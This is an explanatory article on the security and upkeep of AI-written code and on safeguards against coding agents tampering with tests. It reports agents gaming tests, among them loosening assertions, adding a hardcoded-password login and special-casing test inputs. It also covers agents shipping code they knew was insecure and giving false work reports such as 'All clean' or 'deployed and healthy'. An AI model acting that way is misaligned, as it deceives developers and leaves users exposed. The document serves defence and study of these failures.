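Security faults are particularly hard for non-programmers to find because an insecure application usually works as intended for its owner. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for such faults in public projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, a service for building websites by chat. They kept only projects that an agent had started and where agents had written at least 90% of the code and made at least 90% of the commits. Of the 9,041 applications left, 984 were live web applications, and they audited 200 of these.

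Four setups of AI auditors produced 11,150 raw reports. After the team removed duplicates and false alarms, two researchers checked each remaining problem and counted it only if both agreed that an attacker could exploit it. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one, and the team rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. In 64% of the applications, people could see or do things they shouldn't have been able to, as on the hotel's booking page.

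In one application, the agent left a note to add the password check later but never added it. Anyone who entered a registered email address could log in. An owner who typed the correct password would have logged in normally and had no reason to suspect a problem.

The study doesn't show that vibe coding is less secure than ordinary programming, because it has no comparable set of applications written by people. It also didn't measure the builders' skill, and many Claude Code users are professional developers. A vulnerability doesn't mean anyone has stolen data.

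Deng and colleagues attribute 23.1% of the vulnerabilities to agents putting an immediate goal, such as a working demo, ahead of security. In one case, an agent responded to a login error by adding a second login with a hardcoded password. This resembles test gaming, since the error disappears but the login is no longer secure. A larger share, 55.5%, came from agents breaking security rules that the request hadn't mentioned, which looks more like ordinary omission. The researchers inferred these causes from the code, its history and its comments, so they can't show what part training played.

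They also recreated 70 of the situations in which agents had introduced a vulnerability, and ran each one three times under eight conditions with newer models. The table shows how often the vulnerability came back under six of them:

| Condition | Vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| Short request in non-expert language | 25.7% |
| Same request, asking for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
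| Same request, with security guidance added to the harness | 11.9% |
| Same request, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Short request, with a stronger model | 26.2% |

A non-programmer can easily add to a prompt that the code should be ready for production. Copying someone else's technical prompt may be a bad idea, because the agents tended to follow detailed instructions literally and use less of their own judgement about security. Across all eight conditions, the vulnerability returned in 434 runs. In 90 of these, the agent recognised the risk and still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or comment that is of little use to someone who doesn't understand it.

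### Private tools that anyone can open

Some data leaks happen without an attack. In May 2026, the security company RedAccess reported on applications and other files that people had made with Lovable, Base44, Netlify and Replit. According to Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026), RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of which (about 1.3%) contained sensitive corporate information.

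WIRED, quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, describes the 5,000 differently. It reported that more than 5,000 applications had almost no security and that around 40% of those, which would be about 2,000, exposed sensitive data. RedAccess sells security products, so it benefits from concern about such leaks. But the news site Axios verified several of the cases itself, including a shipping company's application that showed which vessels were going to which ports.

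The agent's code may not be at fault in these cases. IANS's *Easy-to-Build, Easy-to-Expose* (2026) attributes the leaks to privacy settings that users had set wrongly or that were public by default. eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* reports that RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, said his mother uses Lovable and wouldn't think about who should have access to what. Some users could not publish privately, because Replit limited private publishing to its Pro and Enterprise plans until May, when it opened the feature to everyone (Replit, 2026).

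### When a flawed tool is worth having

The main reply to these findings is that many of these users couldn't build software before. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers agreed strongly that vibe coding lets them make software they couldn't have made otherwise, while the typical professional was neutral. Many of their projects are also modest. About 59% of non-developers had used vibe coding for creative or hobby projects and 52% for small scripts, but only 17% for production work in their jobs.

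A tool with faults can still be useful. Suppose an agent writes the hotel owner a program that plans the cleaning rota and saves two hours a week. If it makes a mistake every tenth week that takes five hours to sort out, the owner still saves an average of 1.5 hours a week. This assumes someone notices the mistakes, which is likely if one sends a cleaner to an occupied room.

The argument is weaker for a booking system, because the owner could already have paid for an existing one. The relevant comparison is then with a product that professionals maintain, and the guests whose data leaks don't share the owner's savings. How much an undetected fault matters therefore depends on what the software does and who relies on it:

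| Use | Who bears the cost of a hidden fault | What a non-programmer can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal script, e.g. to sort photos | Mostly the user | Run it on a copy and compare a few results by hand |
| Internal tool, e.g. a cleaning rota | The user and colleagues | Keep the old method running alongside it for a while, and check who can open it |
| Product that holds other people's data | Customers, who usually can't inspect it | Have someone who can read the code review it before launch |

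The advice in the last row is close to what SaaStr concluded after its incident. It recommends these services for prototypes and non-critical applications, and ordinary development practices for systems a business depends on.

The boundaries between these uses are easy to cross by accident. A personal script can do serious harm if it deletes the only copy of a file or miscalculates a tax bill. The shipping company's application looks like an internal tool, but anyone who found its address could read it. The hotel's cleaning rota would pose a similar risk if the owner added guests' names and arrival times and left the page public.

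## Effects on codebases over time

Software usually outlives the session that produced it, whether a hotel owner or a professional developer asked for it. Each change starts from the code, tests and settings that earlier changes left behind, so one agent's shortcut becomes part of the next agent's starting point. Suppose several agents work on the booking site over half a year:

- One loosens the test for eight-night stays so that it accepts 800 as well as the correct 720. A developer later repairs the discount but not the test. When another agent rewrites the pricing code and brings the old mistake back, the test passes.
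- One writes a new discount function and leaves the old, unused one in place. When the hotel raises its discount to 15%, another agent finds the old function first and changes that, so no guest gets the higher discount.
- One puts `@ts-nocheck` at the top of the pricing file to silence two harmless messages. It also silences a serious one that a later change would have caused.
- One gives a price test a tolerance of 100. Another agent copies that tolerance into a test of the city tax, which is only 20, so the new test would pass if the site charged no tax at all.

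The last kind of shortcut could spread furthest, because agents are supposed to follow a project's conventions and nothing marks the tolerance as a mistake.

The harm can grow even if agents take shortcuts at a steady rate. Suppose a website gets ten new faults a month and its tests catch nine of them. If new shortcuts lower the share caught by two percentage points every month, the tests miss 3.4 of the ten faults in the twelfth month. Over the year they miss about 28 faults, compared with 12 if the share had stayed at 90%.

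### Agents that build on agents' code

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agents did the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Their solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work, and the gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. The share of tasks they solved with all the earlier tests still passing fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

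The agents never saw the tests, so a fault from one task could carry over unnoticed into the next, as it could in a project where somebody had deleted the relevant test. In one project, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting text into lines and then reused the logic in the next task. When agents started from their own code, that code failed earlier tests in 68% of cases, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the starting code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' (56.6% and 54.3%).

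The harm therefore came mainly from unrepaired faults rather than from code that was harder to work with. With the tests hidden, these faults were mostly ordinary failures, not test-gaming, and in 28% of the failing cases the agent produced no valid change. The comparison also favours the developers, because Pan and colleagues kept only sequences in which the developers' changes passed the tests.

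Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code can be harder for agents to build on even when it passes its tests. They removed the code inside working functions, had agents rewrite it, and kept the versions that passed the project's existing tests. Agents then tried to solve a further problem, starting from either the rewritten code or the human original. They did worse with the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points, and better in three.

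Most standard measures of complexity didn't explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. For example, a rewritten function might return zero for a negative number of nights where the original raised an exception. If no test covers that case, both versions pass, and the change matters only when later code relies on the exception. The models date from 2025 or early 2026. They tried each task once per condition, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Both studies also used agents for the later work, so they don't show how much harder the code would be for people to work on.

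Agents can copy bad practices from the code around them, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when researchers showed it submissions that gamed the tests. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that insecure existing code made new code up to 12.5% less secure in backend applications and up to 49.0% less secure in C and C++ repositories. Agents may also overlook code they should reuse. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that they read 83.6% of the relevant existing code in the first round of work on a project but only 35.4% in the fifth, which makes them more likely to write a second version of something the project already has.

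Untidy code doesn't necessarily cause failures, though. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi (2026) ran Claude Code 660 times on pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in tidiness. The pass rate was the same, but on the tidier code the agent used 7% to 8% less text and went back to files 34% less often. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells tools for keeping code clean and would have wanted the tidier code to have a higher pass rate.

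### Projects before and after they adopted agents

Studies of real repositories cover months instead of a few tasks, but they measure AI-assisted code as a whole, so none of them isolates how much of any effect comes from test gaming. Their measures would also miss much of the gaming, because a line that special-cases a test is short and simple and usually raises no warning, and an ignore comment can remove a warning from the count without fixing the problem.

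The better studies compare the change in projects that adopted a tool with the change in similar projects that didn't, which removes trends that affect both. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) did this for the code editor Cursor, and *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) did it for agents that submit pull requests. Both followed the effects for six months after adoption. *Cognitive complexity* is a score for how hard code is to follow. It rises with nested loops and conditions.

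| | Cursor | Agents, in projects with no earlier AI editor | Agents, in projects with an earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters / comparison projects | 806 / 1,380 | 401 / 606 | 117 / 73 |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6% (could be chance) |
| Warnings from code checkers | +30% | +18% | +19% (could be chance) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (could be chance) | +8% (could be chance) | −1% (could be chance) |

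A program gains warnings and complexity as it grows, even if the new code is as good as the old. When He, Miller and colleagues adjusted for code size and the pace of work, Cursor's effect on warnings disappeared and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%.

The gain in speed was also brief. Commits rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no clear gain afterwards. Projects with more complexity and more warnings went on to add less code, so the extra complexity may have slowed them down. But complexity rose by 42%, and it would have had to increase about threefold to cancel out the gain. The researchers think the gain also faded because some developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it.

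The figures for agents are also less reliable because, two months before the first agent pull request, projects that already used an AI editor had higher complexity than the comparison projects. Agents can't have caused that difference, and Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning. Most of these projects adopted agents between April and July 2025, so the results describe older models.

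Results varied widely between projects around the average. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the same projects by whether they had committed files that configure AI tools, such as coding standards or rules for agents. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% without such files and 27% with them, while commits grew by roughly a third in both groups. The files may help, but teams that write them may also be more careful in general, and the paper presents the link as a hypothesis to test.

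Higher complexity inside functions doesn't have to damage a program's overall structure. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 similar ones, counting structural problems such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. Over six months, the amount of code grew by 12.8%, while the number of problems rose by only 1.1%, which could easily be due to chance. Problems per line therefore fell by 6.7%, but the researchers don't count this as an improvement because it came from added code rather than fewer problems. The effect was still growing at six months, so a longer study could find a different result.

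*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) drew on 37,623 pull requests and followed merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the coding agents differed more from one another than from people.

### How long AI-written code and its faults last

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed about 649,000 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests for at least five months. By the end of 2025, developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones, though they might be expected to replace agents' code sooner if it were much worse. Within the same project, the rate of change was about 17% lower for agents' lines. The rates did not differ in the first two weeks, and the overall difference was not clearly more than chance when every line counted equally instead of every pull request.

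Since faulty lines can also survive unnoticed, Rahman and colleagues looked for signs of hidden faults in later changes to the code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed lines written by agents and 32.5% of those that changed lines written by humans, a small difference that could be due to chance. This is some evidence against there being many hidden faults, at least of the kind that surface within months.

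Estimates of how long code survives depend on how survival is defined. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) studied 32.5 million lines in 120 projects and found that half survive for at least 3.0 years, or 1.3 years if moving or rewording a line counts as removing it. About a quarter disappeared with their whole file or in a large deletion, which is weak evidence about the quality of any particular line. Repository studies also miss code that developers throw away early. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) found that developers abandoned 31% of the AI suggestions they had accepted, all within 15 minutes of accepting them.

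Liu and colleagues tracked 464,900 problems that AI-written commits had introduced and found that 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers remove most problems early or not at all, though the older problems came from different tools and projects. One problem that remained was a web request with no time limit, written by the agent Devin in December 2024, which could leave the program waiting forever for a reply.

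AI-written commits also fixed existing problems. They removed 439,817 *code smells*, which are signs of poor style or structure, and added 432,748, a small net improvement. But they added more errors that could make a program fail than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Liu and colleagues had no human commits for comparison.

### Much more code, slightly more software

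In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) asked how much of the extra coding reaches users. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. MIT Sloan also notes that downloads and user reviews didn't increase to match.

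Poor code could explain part of this pattern, if developers spend the time they save on repairs or if users reject bad apps. But the pattern could also arise without a loss of quality. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 for writing code and 64 for planning, review, testing and approval. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes about 13 hours and the whole release takes about 77. The team can then publish 30% more releases, although it writes code 180% faster. Demirer and colleagues favour this explanation, that human work at the later stages limits output.

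Developers may also split the same work into more commits, or build tools for themselves that they never meant to release. New apps take time to find an audience, and people have limited time for apps. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use. It measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so it can't show whether the new apps are worse or just harder to find.

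### Surveys about debugging and failures

Two industry surveys report more negative results, but both sponsors sell products meant to fix the problem they describe. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey by the firm Coleman Parkes for Undo, which sells AI tools for finding the causes of faults. The survey concluded that agents had sped up writing code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it.

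LocalStack, which sells environments for testing cloud software, ran the other survey. *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 54% of respondents said they encounter more bugs in AI-generated code. But 65% said their teams produce at least twice as much code as before, so they could see more bugs even if each line were as reliable as ever. Also, 97% had seen failures in live systems that their test environments can't reliably catch. These include network problems and differences in resource limits, which can break code written by people just as easily.

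## Safeguards against test tampering and false reports

Developers can't change a commercial model's training, but they control the agent's instructions, the files it can edit and the checks on its work. They need several safeguards because each covers only some of the problems. Protecting a test file, for example, prevents an agent from loosening the test but not from writing code that works only for the test's inputs.

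### A written specification

A written specification gives the developer something besides the tests to judge the work by. It should list what will change, what must stay the same and which results count as success.

An agent can write the first draft of the criteria for finished work. In a set-up Anthropic describes, one agent builds an application, another tests it, and the two agree in writing on what "done" means before each stage. When they built a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor stage. The engineer behind the set-up kept detailed technical design out of the overall plan because a mistake there would carry over into the code. An earlier Anthropic set-up, summarised by ZenML, used a list of features with test steps and a pass or fail status to keep agents from declaring the project finished too early.

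The main drawback is the time it takes to read the draft specification. An agent that leaves the August exception out of its code may also leave it out of the specification, so the person who asked for the change needs to check the draft. The evidence comes mostly from engineers' experience. In Anthropic's trials, the building agent attempted less when it had no plan to work from.

### Permission to stop

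An agent that can't finish a task honestly needs an acceptable way to end it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to 102 solvable repair tasks. In one case, the agent couldn't edit the program's files and only a person could give it access. Eight models tried the tasks with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person. Even without the tool, they could end the task and mark their work as unverified.

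When the obstacle required outside help, agents typically had enough evidence to recognise this after seven or eight steps. The table shows what they did next:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Continued until the harness stopped them | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords as well as removing assertions and skipping tests, so the drop doesn't measure test tampering alone. The tool also came with instructions to use it, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the tool. In *ImpossibleBench*, a similar option greatly reduced cheating by two OpenAI models.

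In ten runs, agents handed over a task too early because of a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Others hardly used the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B, for example, handed over only 19.7% of the blocked tasks. An AI judge found that 35.7% of the hand-over notes didn't fully describe what the agent had done and verified, so the instructions should ask for this explicitly.

### A rule about which tests may change

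The simplest rule bans all edits to tests, but it can stop agents from doing necessary work. Faros AI's *Why AI coding agents actually fail (it's not the model)* describes six models working on the same 100 benchmark tasks. An AI judge compared each result with a list of requirements and explained every failure. Of roughly 4,000 failures, the largest group (247) came from agents that misread their instructions or followed them too literally. The main cause was the line "DO NOT MODIFY: Tests, configuration files", since many tasks required new tests or updated expected values. In one repository, agents took the line as a ban on *adding* tests, which caused 52 failures. Some agents wrote good tests in temporary files that CI would never run.

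The 247 failures are about 6% of the total, and not all of them involve this line. The agents also may not have been at fault, since they obeyed a direct instruction that contradicted the requirements. Using a stronger model didn't help. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the six, had 63 failures of this kind. Faros AI, which sells tools for analysing engineering work, recommends telling agents not to *weaken* existing tests. The company ran each model only once, so it didn't measure how much the new wording would help.

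*FrogNano* has a useful definition of weakening. Its reviewers flag a changed test only if the test now accepts behaviour that the correct solution would reject, or can no longer fail in any meaningful way. Users don't have a correct solution to compare with, but they can use the specification instead. A rule based on this might read:

> You may add tests. Change an existing test only if the specification changes its expected result, and list the old and new values and the reason. Never delete, skip or loosen a test to make it pass. If a test seems wrong, stop and report it.

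Agents don't always follow written rules. In *Your AI coding agent is gaslighting you*, Slim describes how Claude Code changed a test to expect 50,000 results per page instead of 20. Slim then banned edits to existing tests, but the rule worked only some of the time and seemed to lose its effect in long sessions. Slim got better results by treating existing tests as read-only, letting the agent edit tests for the new feature, and making it stop and report if an existing test failed. This is one developer's impression, and Slim promotes a tool based on these rules.

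### Protected test files

The harness can enforce a rule that the model might not follow. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code explains how to set up a *hook*, a command that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. One example runs before each edit and checks the file's path against a list of protected files. If it finds a match, it blocks the edit and gives the agent the reason so the agent can adjust. A hook can also ask the user for approval, which is better for tests that sometimes need to change. The list of protected files should include stored outputs and CI settings as well as tests.

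Making test files read-only prevents much test tampering, and in *ImpossibleBench* it barely affected performance on solvable tasks. It doesn't prevent special-casing or silent fallbacks, which are in the program itself. The restriction applies to whole files, so allowing edits to update one test exposes every other test in the file. Each request for approval to edit a test file interrupts the user, who may start approving edits without reading them.

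### The original tests on a clean copy

Once the agent has finished, the developer can check its work without relying on anything it left in its workspace. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes a procedure that also works for ordinary projects:

1. Extract the agent's changes to the program, leaving out its changes to the tests.
2. Apply them to a fresh copy of the project from before the task.
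3. Add tests that the agent had no access to, and run them.

In an ordinary project, developers can check the agent's work with the original tests, which restores any test the agent deleted, skipped or loosened. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows its grader the agent's changes alongside the output of tests and linters, so the grader can see whether the agent rewrote the suite.

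The procedure requires an extra test run and some reading. A few original tests should fail when the project's intended behaviour changes, so the developer needs to find the reason for each failure. Code that special-cases the test inputs will still pass, because the original tests use the same inputs.

A script can also compare the number of tests, skips and suppressed checks before and after the change. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani suggests searching each change for skip markers before committing it, and having a reviewing agent block commented-out tests. Osmani adds such rules only after a real failure, which limits false alarms. Counting takes almost no effort, but it misses loosened assertions, which don't change the totals.

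### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* can detect loosened assertions. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty version. It might change `nights >= 7` to `nights > 7`, or a plus to a minus. If at least one test fails, the suite has caught the fault. The *mutation score* is the percentage of faults caught, so a suite that catches 30 of 50 scores 60%.

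If an agent then edits the tests and they catch only 24 of the same 50 faults, the score drops to 48%, and the developer can look at the six faults the tests no longer catch to see where they became weaker. It's important to use the same faults both times because, with a new random set of 50, the score could easily differ by seven points in either direction by chance.

Many projects instead measure *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, points out that coverage doesn't show whether the tests checked anything about the code's behaviour. Loosening an assertion leaves coverage unchanged. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) divides the faults that tests miss into those on lines no test runs and those that survive because the assertions are too weak.

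A mutation score of 60% isn't necessarily bad. In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, Leith (2026) measured 58.3% for part of Django, a mature project with mostly human-written tests, and 58.8% for a program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote along with its tests. Leith notes that mutation scores have no validated absolute scale but can help rank test suites of similar size. Some planted faults are impossible to catch. For example, changing `nights >= 7` to `nights > 6` makes no difference when stays last a whole number of nights.

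Mutation testing measures whether the tests fail when faults are planted in the program, but it doesn't show whether the original program is correct. If the code and its tests both wrongly limit the discount to stays of exactly seven nights, the score can still be high. It's also slow, since running a four-minute test suite once for each of 50 faults takes over three hours. Developers can save time by planting faults only in code related to the change.

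The missed faults can also help an agent write better tests. In Otterson's main experiment, a model wrote tests for four Python programs, and a second instance of the same model received a list of the faults those tests had missed. The second instance wrote additional tests that caught an average of 78% of the missed faults.

### What agents' own tests add

Agents can write good tests. Leith undid the code change that accompanied each test, then checked whether the test failed. It did for 96.6% of the tests written by Claude, compared with 97.7% of the tests in Django and 95.4% of those in pandas, another large Python project. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), based on more than 200,000 files, found that agents' assertions were about as strong as people's. But agents' tests were more likely to be *flaky*, meaning they can pass or fail on the same code, which makes it harder to compare results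 before and after a change.

However, writing tests doesn't seem to help agents much when they fix bugs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, ran four models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They told two of the models to write new test files and the other two not to, and compared the results with earlier runs that left the choice to the model:

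| Model | New instruction | Solved with the original prompt | Solved with the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though a drop of about six percentage points for Kimi is still consistent with the data. Without new tests, Kimi processed 49% less input text per task. The test files agents wrote contained more statements that printed values than assertions that checked them, so the agents may have used these files largely to explore the program.

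The study suggests that a new test written by the agent shouldn't make a developer much more confident in its fix. If the agent misunderstood the request, its test probably contains the same misunderstanding. The study doesn't measure how useful the tests would be for later changes, and its models are about a year old.

### Held-out acceptance tests

An *acceptance test* checks that the software does what the customer needs, for instance by making a booking and reading the invoice. If the agent can't see the test, it can't tailor its code to the expected answer.

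*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the company StrongDM that has AI agents write all its code, with no human review. The agents passed narrow tests by taking shortcuts, such as writing functions that always return true. The team now writes "scenarios" that describe what users should be able to do, often storing them outside the codebase, and a model estimates how often the software would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs. This is the company's own account and gives no fault rates. The method is also expensive, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models.

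Withholding some existing tests takes less work. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for test gaming, removes a random 30% of each task's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. This catches code that special-cases the visible tests, but it can miss faults that appear only when features interact. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested did worst on these interactions.

Held-out tests also catch more faults when they cover more varied cases. If a fault affects one booking in five, three random bookings have a 49% chance of revealing it and ten have an 89% chance. Someone has to write these tests, keep them up to date, and replace any whose details they have shared with the agent, because those are no longer held out. Agents still need some visible tests, since they solved fewer tasks in *ImpossibleBench* when researchers hid all the tests.

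### Evidence for each claim

A passing test doesn't show that the work report is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* suggests questions for each of its four kinds of false claim. Adapted slightly, they are:

| Possible problem | Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | Which results and conditions did the agent check? | Output for each required result, and a list of what remains unchecked |
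| Misreported observation | What does the full record show? | The complete output, including warnings |
| Misattributed evidence | Does the evidence belong to this version? | The commit that the agent tested or deployed |
| Faulty explanation | What rules out other causes? | A check that gives different results for different causes |

One agent cut a linter's output down to a line stating that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean". That line showed that the linter had finished, but not whether it had found errors. Another agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. Developers should therefore ask for the original output rather than the agent's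 summary.

For important claims, a reviewer can repeat the check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a service rejects invalid input. The reviewer finds the code responsible, sends it invalid input and sees whether the code rejects it.

Checking every claim this way would take too long, so reviewers should focus on claims that affect what they merge or deploy. A detector can flag doubtful claims. Agents might respond to these demands by claiming too little, which would hide real progress. Yang and colleagues proposed the questions but haven't tested whether they improve reviewers' decisions.

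### A separate reviewer

The engineer who described Anthropic's set-up found that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. A separate reviewing agent did better, but only after several rounds of adjustment. At first it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions.

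The full set-up, which also included a planning agent, cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The single agent's game maker produced a game that didn't respond to the player, while the full set-up's game was playable. The comparison covered only one project, and the planner contributed to the difference. With a newer model, the reviewer became unnecessary on tasks the model could already do reliably.

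A reviewer can still miss gaming. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested models on 517 artificial session records, about half of which contained some form of reward hacking. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45 out of 100 when it judged each record alone and 63 when it compared several. Models were worse at spotting gaming when doing so required understanding what the code was for.

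Showing the reviewer several attempts at the same task may help with important changes. The reviewer's instructions should name what to look for, such as expected values that changed without a reason, special cases and silent fallbacks. A reviewer that runs the same model as the coding agent may share its misunderstandings.

### One change taken through the checks

Suppose the booking site raises its discount for stays of seven nights or longer from 10% to 15%. According to the specification, existing bookings keep their old price and the confirmation email shows the new one. Two tests need new expected values. An eight-night stay at 100 a night should cost 680 instead of 720, and the invoice for ten nights plus a cleaning fee of 20 should be 870 instead of 920.

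The developer tells the agent to stop if any other test seems to need changing, and protects every test file except the one for prices and invoices. The agent reports that the new discount works and all 200 tests pass. The later checks find several problems:

| Check | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Test and skip counts | 200 tests and no skips, as before | None found |
| Original tests on a clean copy | 197 pass and 3 fail | Two failures are expected. The third is a refund test, in which the agent changed the refund for an old booking from 630 to 595 |
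| Mutation testing | The tests catch 28 of 50 faults, down from 30 | The invoice test now accepts any total below 920, so it no longer notices if the program omits or subtracts the cleaning fee |
| Held-out acceptance test | The email for a nine-night stay shows 810 instead of 765 | The email code has its own copy of the old rate |
| Evidence for the report | The agent has no output from sending an email | The claim that the discount works went beyond what the agent had checked |
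| Separate reviewer | A booking with no creation date gets the new rate without warning | The program could refund the wrong amount |

The agent makes refunds use the price the guest paid, restores the original refund test, and requires exactly 870 in the invoice test. It also corrects the email and makes the program report an error when the creation date is missing. On a new clean copy, only the two expected tests fail, and the updated tests again catch 30 of the 50 faults. The held-out test now finds 765 in the email.

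The agent's new report includes the output of these checks and lists the amount the payment service refunds as unverified, because the test site can't make real payments. Before announcing the discount, the developer cancels an old booking made for testing and checks that the full 630 comes back.
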